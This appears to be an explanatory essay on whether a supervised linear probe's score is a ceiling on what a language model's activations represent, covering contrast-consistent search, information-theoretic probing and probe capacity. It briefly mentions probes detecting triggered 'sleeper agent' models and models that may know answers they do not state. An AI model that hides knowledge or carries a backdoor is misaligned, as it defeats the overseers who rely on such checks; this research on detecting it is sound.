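# Is a supervised probe a ceiling on what a model internally represents?

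## What is a supervised probe, and why is it called a ceiling?

A supervised probe is a small classifier that reads one property, such as whether a statement is true, from the internal workings of a neural network. Researchers train it on examples with known answers and leave the network itself unchanged. Probes began as a tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and are now also used in research on drawing out what a language model knows but may not say. Papers in that field often call the supervised probe's score a "ceiling" and compare it with the scores of methods that work without correct answers. "Ceiling" could mean that the score limits other probes of the same form, every possible way of reading the same internals, or the model's knowledge itself.

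### Activations and layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the step in essence as

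h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in material from other tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network inside the layer that transforms each token's vector by itself. So the vector at any layer is a running total of the original token and everything the layers up to that point have added.

These vectors are the model's activations. Users see only the output text, but anyone who can run the model on their own machine can save the activations. Researchers who study a whole sentence usually take the vector at its last token, because in most current language models only that position draws on the whole sentence.

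### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. She writes or downloads a few hundred statements, feeds each one to the model, and saves the activations at one layer. She attaches a label to each vector, 1 for true and 0 for false, and sets part of the collection aside for testing. On the rest she fits a logistic regression, the usual form of a linear probe:

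p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector of activations, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a number p between 0 and 1, which is read as the probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log(probability assigned to the correct label). The probe classifies a statement as true when p exceeds 0.5.

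The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the probe divides that space with a flat boundary perpendicular to w. All the flat boundaries possible at one layer form a probe family, the set of functions that training can choose from. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, belongs to a larger family whose boundaries can be curved.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear classifier probe to study what each layer of a network contributes. In the networks they examined, classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear probe at deeper layers. By contrast, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, in which the middle layers best predicted whether a statement was true. After some preprocessing,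 their classifier labelled 94% of test statements correctly from the activations of layer 12. In later layers, the information either disappeared or stopped being linearly separable. A probe's score therefore depends on the layer as well as the model.

In the experiments of *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), probes had 400 training examples in spaces of 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random, so only its accuracy on held-out statements is evidence about the activations.

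Researchers report that score in two ways. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies four of the six correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. It ranks eight of the nine true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.89. The two measures differ because accuracy depends on the threshold, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

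Probes can score very high on properties that matter for safety. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. A linear detector separated triggered from ordinary behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though its training data was generic question-and-answer pairs that contained no trigger.

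### Where the word "ceiling" comes from

All of this needs correct labels, and safety researchers worry most about cases where nobody can supply them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) start from that problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors they don't notice. The researchers wanted to find the model's own representation of truth without telling the model or the probe what is true.

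Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), replaces labels with the logical rule that exactly one of two opposite answers is true. For each yes-no question, it forms one statement ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and records the model's activations on both. It then subtracts the average activation of each group from the activations in that group, so that the probe cannot just detect the final word. A linear probe of the form given above assigns the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the sum of two losses. The consistency loss, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², is zero when the probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², penalises it unless at least one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5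 give 0.25, and two probabilities of 0 give 1.

The two penalties do not determine which side of the boundary means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and reported the better one. This introduces a small amount of supervision. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that CCS trains without labels but still needs them for scoring. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also reports that CCS does not reliably find a good solution on every dataset.

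Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the labels, used 60% for training and 40% for testing, and phrased each task in about nine different ways. They compared CCS with three other methods. Plain prompting takes whichever answer the model assigns a higher probability. Calibrated prompting does the same but shifts the threshold so that the two answers come out equally often, which corrects a model's bias towards one of them. The third method was logistic regression with the correct labels, trained and tested on each dataset separately.

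| Method | Correct labels in training? | Mean accuracy | Spread across phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated prompting | No | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | No | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Labelled logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The means cover five models and leave out T0, which was trained on nine of the ten datasets. The spread is the average standard deviation across prompt wordings, in percentage points.

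CCS beat calibrated prompting by four points, which was the paper's main result. It trailed the labelled probe by 12.5 points on average, with a gap of under 8 points for DeBERTa and UnifiedQA and nearly 18 for RoBERTa. Since the labels were balanced, guessing would score about 50%, so CCS gained 21.2 points over guessing and the labelled probe gained 33.7. CCS therefore recovered 63% of the possible gain, but only if the probe's 83.7% is really an upper limit.

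The paper says of logistic regression (LR), "We treat LR as a ceiling since it uses labeled data". CCS does not use labels, so one expects LR to do better. The set-up also gives the term a little more support. LR received the activations of both statements in each pair. CCS favours "Yes" exactly when the weighted sum for the "Yes" statement exceeds the one for the "No" statement, which is a linear rule on the pair. LR could therefore have chosen any decision rule available to CCS.

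In an appendix caption in the same paper, above results for the regression at different layers, Burns and colleagues make the stronger claim that the regression is "the ceiling of all possible methods". They give no argument for this, and it may just be loose wording. They are more careful when they describe CCS, which they say needs activations that contain "useful information" about the answers. By this they mean that someone with the correct labels could train a small supervised probe on those activations and reach high accuracy. Under this definition, the probe cannot miss useful information, because its success is what "useful information" means. They repeat the idea when they discuss the limitations of CCS, and add that a separating direction of this kind requires a model that can evaluate whether the input is true and actively does so.

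### The word in current use

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) still uses the label. It lists "Supervised probe (ceiling)" among the methods it compares on deliberately difficult datasets with the Llama 3.1 models, along with "Golden few-shot (ceiling)", a prompt that includes solved examples with correct answers. The two cannot both be the best achievable score unless they tie, but the comparison does not require them to be. Both use information that the competing methods lack, to show how much performance is lost without supervision. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer for their probes by where CCS, another method, had performed best on a set of unmodified maths problems, so their supervised ceiling is a ceiling only for that layer.

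*Geometric Evolution Maps* explicitly describes the supervised score as a bound, and reports that a method for settings without labels recovers roughly 97% of it. Like the 63% above, this figure is a percentage of a supervised score, so its meaning depends on what the supervised probe limits.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses "ceiling" differently, to mean the best prediction that anyone could make from the network's full input, regardless of what the network does with it. Garg trained small transformers on simulated meta-analyses, which require combining the results of several studies, and could calculate this limit exactly because he knew the process that generated the data. The score was R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. For one quantity that the task requires, the input allowed an R² of 0.82, while probes on the largest model's activations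 reached 0.64. The network may have discarded the missing information, or the activations may hold it in a form that the probes missed. A supervised probe's score alone does not distinguish these cases, and in most work on language models nobody can calculate the limit set by the input.

### Three readings

"Ceiling" could mean more than one thing, so it helps to name each meaning and ask how a person could safely use a figure like 83.7% under it.

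**A ceiling on same-form probes** is the best score that any probe of the same family could reach on the same data. For a linear probe at one layer, no choice of weights would score higher. If 83.7% is a ceiling in this sense, CCS can improve by at most 12.5 points, and a label-free linear probe that reached 83% could improve by at most 0.7 points. The ceiling would not apply to probes with curved boundaries or to probes at other layers, so it would still be sensible to try both.

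**A ceiling on any decoder** is the best score that any function of the activations could reach. This claim is much stronger than the previous one and includes it, since a limit on all functions also limits linear ones. If it held, no function of those activations could remove the remaining 16.3% of errors, so replacing the linear probe with a large neural network would not help. An auditor could also certify that information is absent, for example by reporting that the activations do not reveal a user's gender if a probe for it scored no better than chance. Barez and colleagues count this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, because a low score could mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

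**A ceiling on the model's knowledge** would cover everything the model knows or believes about the question. Neither of the other readings implies this one, because they concern the contents of some vectors and this one concerns the whole model. A model might know something that the chosen layer and token do not show, and its activations might also carry information it never uses, which Barez and colleagues describe as possible "leftover" material from earlier processing. This reading matters when someone uses a probe to check a model's honesty. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer and the supervised probe cannot find the right one in its activations either. If the probe's score is a ceiling on knowledge, the model made an honest mistake and the investigation can stop, but otherwise the model may have known the right answer.

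## Does a probe's score set an upper or a lower limit on the information in activations?

A ceiling on what any decoder could extract is an upper limit on how much information the activations contain, which information theory measures in bits. A probe's score sets a lower limit on that amount, because the activations contain at least as much information as the probe extracted, and possibly far more.

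### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the activations. A label T that takes the value t with probability p(t) has entropy

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A yes/no label with equally common answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% of the answers are "yes", the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because a guess of "yes" is usually right.

Let R stand for the activations. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and makes perfect use of it. Mutual information is the reduction:

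I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

For the balanced yes/no label, the mutual information is 1 bit if the activations determine the label and 0 bits if they are independent of it.

### Why a probe gives a lower bound

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed treating a probe as a way to estimate mutual information. H(T) is easy to estimate by counting labels. H(T | R) is harder, because it depends on p(t | r), the true probability of each label given the activations, which nobody knows. A probe supplies a substitute, q(t | r), and its average loss on held-out examples is the cross-entropy:

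H_q(T | R) = average of −log₂ q(correct label | activations)

This is the loss that logistic regression minimises, with logarithms in base 2 so that the result is in bits. To relate it to the true conditional entropy, start from the definition of H(T | R) as the average of −log₂ p(t | r), and multiply and divide by q inside the logarithm. That splits the average in two:

H(T | R) = H_q(T | R) − average of log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

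The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of bits the probe loses by using q instead of p. It can't be negative. Since ln x is never larger than x − 1, the average of ln(q/p) is at most the average of q/p − 1, and that is at most zero because the probabilities in q sum to one. The probe's cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true conditional entropy, and so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

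A probe's score sets only a lower limit on the information in activations. If a linear probe has a held-out cross-entropy of 0.45 bits on a balanced yes/no label, the activations contain at least 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits about the label. If a better probe reaches 0.20 bits, they contain at least 0.80. The remaining 0.20 bits could be information the activations lack, error in the probe, or both, and the cross-entropy gives only their sum.

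The lower bound is calculated from a probe's probabilities, but many papers report accuracy. A probe that is right 83.7% of the time, the average for Burns and colleagues' regression trained on labels, could assign a probability of 0.837 to whichever answer it picks. On a balanced binary label, its cross-entropy would be 0.64 bits, giving a lower bound of only 0.36 bits of information. An overconfident probe can do much worse, even with higher accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time but gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0001 whenever it is wrong, those errors add 1.33 bits to its average cross-entropy. The lower bound is then negative and useless.

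The cross-entropy must also be measured on held-out data, because a probe that has fitted random training labels would seem to show a full bit of information where there is none. Even held-out loss is only an estimate, which approaches the true value as the test set grows.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They disagree with advocates of control tasks, who prefer simpler probes.

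A lower bound is enough for some purposes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses one to show that a model fails to use information it has. If a linear probe's predictions have more mutual information with the target value than the model's output does, the activations must contain information that the output lacks. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the total information in the activations. But a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is missing, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) also points out.

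### The upper limit comes from the input

A real upper limit does exist, but it doesn't come from a probe. The network computes its activations from the input text S. Anyone who can predict a label from the activations could therefore predict it equally well from the text, by running the network first. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that no processing of a quantity can add information about something else:

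I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The limit on a probe's score can change with the data. In Garg's simulated meta-analyses, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when random error within each study came to outweigh the real differences between studies. The best R² possible from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe went from 78% of the limit to 85%. Most of the drop therefore came from the change in the data, although the probe's R² alone makes it look as if the representation stopped working.

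For many language tasks, the limit is perfect prediction. In the board game Othello, the list of moves determines the position of every disc, so Garg sets the limit at exactly 1. He could not estimate a limit for probes of truth, so he set it to 1 as well. That value is reasonable when each statement has one correct label. For example, the text "2,147,483,647 is prime" determines whether the statement is true, so the text contains the whole bit of information as measured by mutual information, even if a reader has no idea how to check it.

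Activations could still contain less information than the text if the network discards some of it. They contain exactly as much if the text can, in principle, be reconstructed from them, because the data-processing inequality then also applies from activations back to text. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that such reconstruction is possible for BERT, an early language model from Google, because its vectors come from a continuous space and two different sentences are extremely unlikely to produce identical vectors.

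Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe can underestimate the information in activations. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. They assumed that BERT's vector for a word in a sentence determines which word it is. The word in turn determines its fastText vector, so under this assumption BERT must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. In Turkish, where the part-of-speech label has an entropy of 3.03 bits, the probe on fastText left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the probe on BERT left 0.36. The fastText result therefore implies at least 2.80 bits of information in BERT, but the estimate from BERT's probe was only 2.67. BERT's estimate was also lower than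 fastText's in five other languages out of eleven. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a limited training set.

### Language models keep almost all of their input

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current chatbots. They showed that, given random starting weights and ordinary training by gradient descent, the function from prompts to last-token activations is injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts always give different activations.

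The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. Transformers are built from real-analytic (very smooth) operations, so either this distance is zero for every choice of weights, or a random draw of weights has zero probability of making it zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that separates the prompts. They then show that gradient descent can't compress the whole range of possible weights onto the set where the distance is zero. Because the vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result covers all of them together. Someone could still deliberately make two prompts share the same activations, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

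They also looked for collisions, meaning different prompts whose activations lie within 0.000001 of each other. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, compared about 5 billion pairs in each search, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

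Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text itself. The activations at one position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can work from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose activations match. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered every one exactly. Their own method recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token web prompts exactly, depending on how widely it searched.

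SIPIT requires the activations at every position, whereas probes for truth usually use only those at the last position. The proof guarantees that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

The proof also treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theory to each layer and tests Llama 3 and Qwen models with rounded activations. It reports no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit rounding, but a modest number with 4-bit rounding, mostly in deeper layers. Very long inputs can also be an exception, since *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that some pairs of different sequences have last-token activations that get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small for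 the computer's number format to represent. For prompts of ordinary length, though, the activations identify the text.

If the text determines the label, so do the activations at any layer where they still identify the prompt. A perfect decoder would score 100% there, so the upper limit is trivially high. A failed probe for a user's gender doesn't show that the activations lack that information, because they contain whatever the prompt contains. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing".

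The proof also covers networks with random weights. An untrained transformer has as much mutual information with the truth of its input as a trained one, so mutual information can't be used to measure what training adds.

### Present but unreadable

Suppose an army intercepts messages encrypted with a simple form of RSA, a cipher that encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a private one. The army has only the public key and wants to know whether each message orders an attack. With unlimited time, it could encrypt every possible message and find the one that matches what it intercepted. The encrypted text therefore determines the message, and has as much mutual information with the order to attack as the plain text does. In practice, a classifier trained on the encrypted text would do no better than chance.

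*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses an RSA example to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for machine learning because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In a simpler example from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a table assigns each sentence its own arbitrary whole number. These numbers have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's activations do, but they are useless without the table.

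Pimentel and colleagues suspected that the search for linguistic information in activations might not be well founded, and asked for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues instead concluded from the same inequality that probing makes sense, but not as a way to estimate mutual information. Their view fits practice better, since a researcher who trains a linear probe wants to know what a simple function can read from the activations.

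### Usable information

Xu and colleagues supplied a definition that fits this purpose. They fix a family V of functions that the observer may use, which for a probe is the probe family, and ask how well the best member of that family can predict the label:

H_V(T | R) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ f(correct label | activations) for any f in V

H_V(T) is the same quantity when the functions receive no activations. The usable information, often called V-information, is the difference:

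I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

The definition requires that the family V let the observer ignore the activations and give the same prediction every time, so that extra input can never make predictions worse. A linear probe can do this by setting all its weights to zero. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that usable information can be much lower with a smaller family, for example when a representation encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form and V contains only linear functions.

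Processing can increase usable information. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, a and b, each independently equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they are equal. The best linear probe on a and b gives each label a probability of 50%, so a linear family has 0 usable bits. If the next layer computes the product ab, a linear probe can predict the label perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information was 1 bit all along.

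In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend this idea beyond prediction with a fixed family. They point out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman using only the rules of its games and a short learning algorithm. Under classical information theory, the result contains almost no new information. They argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power, and that the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another.

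Usable information also explains why a probe's score changes from layer to layer even when nearly all of the input survives at every layer. In Llama models, *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) found generally more usable information about the context in intermediate layers than in the final one. Hewitt and colleagues measured a similar decline in ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe extracted 0.20 bits more about a word's part of speech from the model's first contextual layer than from plain word vectors, and 0.16 bits more from the second layer. When they also gave the probe the plain word vectors, the gains became 0.22 and 0.20. This halved the drop between layers, which suggests that the word's identity was harder for a linear probe to read at the second layer.

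Under this definition, "ceiling" has an exact meaning: I_V is a ceiling on same-form probes, measured in bits. No function in V can extract more from those activations on average. But an actual probe only approximates the best member of its family, so its score is a lower bound on this ceiling too. For a linear probe with a free constant term, H_V(T) equals H(T), and the quantities line up as follows:

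H(T) − probe's cross-entropy ≤ I_V(R → T) ≤ I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S) ≤ H(T)

In the earlier example, the linear probe gave a lower bound of 0.55 bits and the better probe gave one of 0.80. The activations therefore contain at least 0.80 bits, but linear functions may not be limited to 0.55, since a better-trained linear probe might also reach 0.80.

Xu and colleagues did prove that the usable information measured on a sample approaches its true value as the sample grows. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

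4 × (complexity of the family) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where N is the number of examples and B limits how far the log-probabilities can be from zero. The complexity term measures how well the family can fit random noise, and for many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. That is a real advantage over mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate in high dimensions. At the usual size of a probing dataset, however, the guarantee is very loose. Take 600 examples, 90% confidence and a probe that never gives a label a probability below 0.7%, so that B is about 5. The second term alone is then about 1.4 bits, more than the entire entropy of a yes/no label.

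### Counting the labels

Usable information describes the best function in a family, however many examples it would take to find it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, include the cost of learning. They imagine a learner that starts with a prior, a set of initial beliefs about the probe's weights, and updates it after seeing a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which the activations then improve its predictions:

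I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

The first term is the cross-entropy of the learner's predictions without the activations, and the second is the cross-entropy of its predictions with them. Both are averaged over the true data distribution.

Unlike the other two measures, this one can be negative. Suppose the learner's loss is 1 bit when it ignores the activations. After 50 examples, its probe may have overfitted, raising the loss with activations to 1.30 bits, so the measure is 1 − 1.30 = −0.30 bits. After 5,000 examples, the loss with activations might be 0.45 bits, so the measure is 0.55 bits. As the number of examples grows without limit, the measure approaches the mutual information if the learner's family includes the true relationship, and the usable information of that family if it doesn't. Both results require some technical conditions on the prior.

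Pimentel and Cotterell traced this curve for parts of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using linear probes and small neural networks trained on anywhere from one example to the full dataset. For grammatical relations in English, BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT gave negative information when examples were scarce, while the simpler fastText vectors already gave positive information. With plenty of English data, ALBERT gave the most. Random word vectors slowly approached the level of fastText, as the theory predicts, because both identify the word and so have the same mutual information with the label, but a probe needs more examples to extract it from the random vectors.

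In this framework, a "ceiling" applies only to a particular learner trained on a particular number of labels. Burns and colleagues trained their labelled regression on about 600 examples per dataset, and it scored 83.7%. More labels could raise that score, and so could a learner whose prior suits the problem better, even with the same labels and the same linear form.

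## When can another probe of the same form beat the supervised one?

For a fixed set of conditions, the ceiling on same-form probes is a theorem, and a very short one. Choose one distribution of examples, one probe family V and one score S, such as accuracy or AUROC. Let f* be the member of V with the highest expected score. Then for any other member g,

S(g) ≤ S(f*)

because that is what "highest" means. It makes no difference how someone found g. She could have used CCS, copied the weights from a probe for another dataset, or drawn them at random.

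The "ceiling" in a results table, however, is the score of a fitted probe f̂, which may not be the best linear rule f*. The labelled regression falls short of f* by S(f*) − S(f̂), and a label-free linear probe g falls short by S(f*) − S(g), so g scores higher whenever its shortfall is smaller. Labels usually reduce the shortfall, but it can still be large if the training set is small, the loss is unsuitable, the mix of labels is skewed or the data changes.

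### Too few examples

A classical result counts how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways to split p points in N dimensions into two classes with a flat boundary through the origin. Now add a point. If some boundary that separates the old points passes through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

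C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and repeated substitution gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [sum of (p − 1 choose i) for i = 0 to N − 1]

The points must be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. A probe's constant term acts as one extra dimension, so a linear probe on d numbers has N = d + 1. When p is at most d + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so C equals 2^p, the number of possible labellings. In a plane, a line can separate three points under all 8 labellings, but four points under only 14 of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings a line cannot separate give one pair of opposite corners "yes" and the other pair "no", as in the earlier example where the label is "yes" when a and b are equal.

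A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit any of the 2^600 possible labellings of 600 examples, including random ones. With 8,194 examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. Cover (1964) therefore put the capacity of such a classifier at two examples per adjustable weight in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

Burns and colleagues were well inside this range, with about 600 training examples per dataset. GPT-J, one of their models, has 4,096 numbers in each vector, and the regression used both vectors in a pair, so it had 8,192 weights and a constant. Pooling all nine or so phrasings of every question, as they did for CCS, would give about 5,400 rows, still fewer than the weights. Many different probes would fit such training data perfectly, and the labels do not determine which of them is f*.

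Cover also asked how often the training data determines the class of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training data perfectly put it in different classes. With no more examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For random labels that happen to be separable, his formula implies that about one new point in nine is still ambiguous at ten examples per dimension, or 40,960 examples for a 4,096-dimensional vector.

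This is a worst case, because Cover set aside the possibility that points of the same class bunch together, and also training methods that place the boundary midway between the classes. Real activations do bunch by label, or the regression could not have scored 83.7% on new questions. The dimension that matters may also be much smaller than the length of the vector. According to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), if the points lie in a subspace, the relevant dimension is that of the subspace. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that the activations in their truth datasets vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, out of 8,192. A probe with a penalty on large weights can make little use of the other directions, so 600 examples may constrain it more than they would if all 8,192 mattered. It would help to plot held-out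 accuracy against the number of labels. If the curve is still rising at 600, then 83.7% is below what the best linear probe could reach.

CCS seems to need very little data. Burns and colleagues found that it sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results varied a lot between datasets. They also found that training on the dataset of interest isn't always the best way to find a probe. CCS probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, 0.6 points higher than the average for CCS probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

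### A training loss that differs from the score

More training data would not always let the supervised probe match the best probe of the same form, because logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, while papers report accuracy or AUROC. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy can have poor accuracy or AUROC.

Take 100 statements and an activation that is a single number. Fifty true statements have the value 1, forty false statements have the value 0, and ten oddly formatted false statements have the value 10. The rule "true if the activation exceeds 0.5" gets 90 of them right. Logistic regression doesn't choose it, because any probe that rates 1 as more likely true than 0 rates 10 as more likely still, and the loss punishes confident errors heavily. The fitted probe has a slightly negative weight, about −0.13, and assigns these probabilities of being true:

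| Activation | Statements | Fitted probability | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 false | 0.55 | No |
| 1 | 50 true | 0.51 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 false | 0.24 | Yes |

The probe's accuracy is 60% and its AUROC is 0.2. Reversing the sign of its weight would raise the AUROC to 0.8. Collecting a million statements in the same proportions would not change these scores. The example is artificial, and in thousands of dimensions a probe could probably find another direction that identifies the odd format. But the theorem applies to each score separately, so a probe that is optimal for cross-entropy is not guaranteed to be optimal for accuracy.

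### The wrong layer or token

The theorem also assumes fixed activations, which researchers often choose to suit a method other than the supervised probe. Burns and colleagues used the last token's activations in the last layer by default. For models with both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, they used whichever half generally gave CCS the lower loss, which was the decoder for T0 and the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA. The labelled regression might have done better with the other half or an earlier layer. CCS did better in the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end.

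Choosing a probe carefully can take a lot of searching. For Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues tried every fifth layer and then, at the five best layers, compared three types of linear probe and three ways of combining tokens. They also tried six strengths of the penalty on large weights. They chose logistic regression at layer 33, using activations averaged over the tokens of the response. They judged probes by how well they transferred between kinds of truth, so even this probe need not be the best one for any single dataset.

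### A tie between prompting and the labelled probe

In the main results of Burns and colleagues, calibrated prompting on T0 averaged 90.5%, the same as the labelled regression used as the ceiling. Unless the two tied on every dataset and phrasing, prompting must have beaten the regression on some of them.

But T0 had already seen most of these datasets in training, including some of the test examples, so its answers drew on far more labelled data than the regression's 600 examples. The tie also disappeared when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. Calibrated prompting fell to 88.2%, while the regression stayed at 90.3%.

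Prompting resembles a linear probe. A language model scores each possible next word with a weighted sum of its final activations, so comparing the scores of "Yes" and "No" is a linear readout whose weights come from the model's own training. But prompting uses the activation just before the answer, while the regression used activations from texts that already contained an answer. The two methods therefore belong to different families, and the theorem does not cover comparisons between them. The T0 result does contradict the stronger phrase "ceiling of all possible methods".

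### Distracting features, imbalance and unanswerable questions

Canavan and colleagues built datasets to resemble situations in which people would need to work without labels. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature, the two labels are equally common, and every question has an answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B for most experiments, the 70B version for the unanswerable questions, and both for a task on computer commands.

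Besides CCS and several kinds of prompting, they tested probes along the direction of greatest variation between paired statements, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and weighted combinations of 128 or 256 probes. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, training on easy examples with reliable labels and applying the result to harder ones. Their easy examples were statements that one number is larger than another.

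One test of distracting features used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. A line in the prompt saying that a professor agreed with that solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements from a fact-checking website, every method except combinations of PCA probes gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

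These results are consistent with the supervised probe being a ceiling. The distractor is uncorrelated with the correct answer, so a supervised probe with enough labels can learn to ignore it. Methods without labels can't use the correct answers to rule out the distractor. Their performance drops, which widens the gap below the ceiling.

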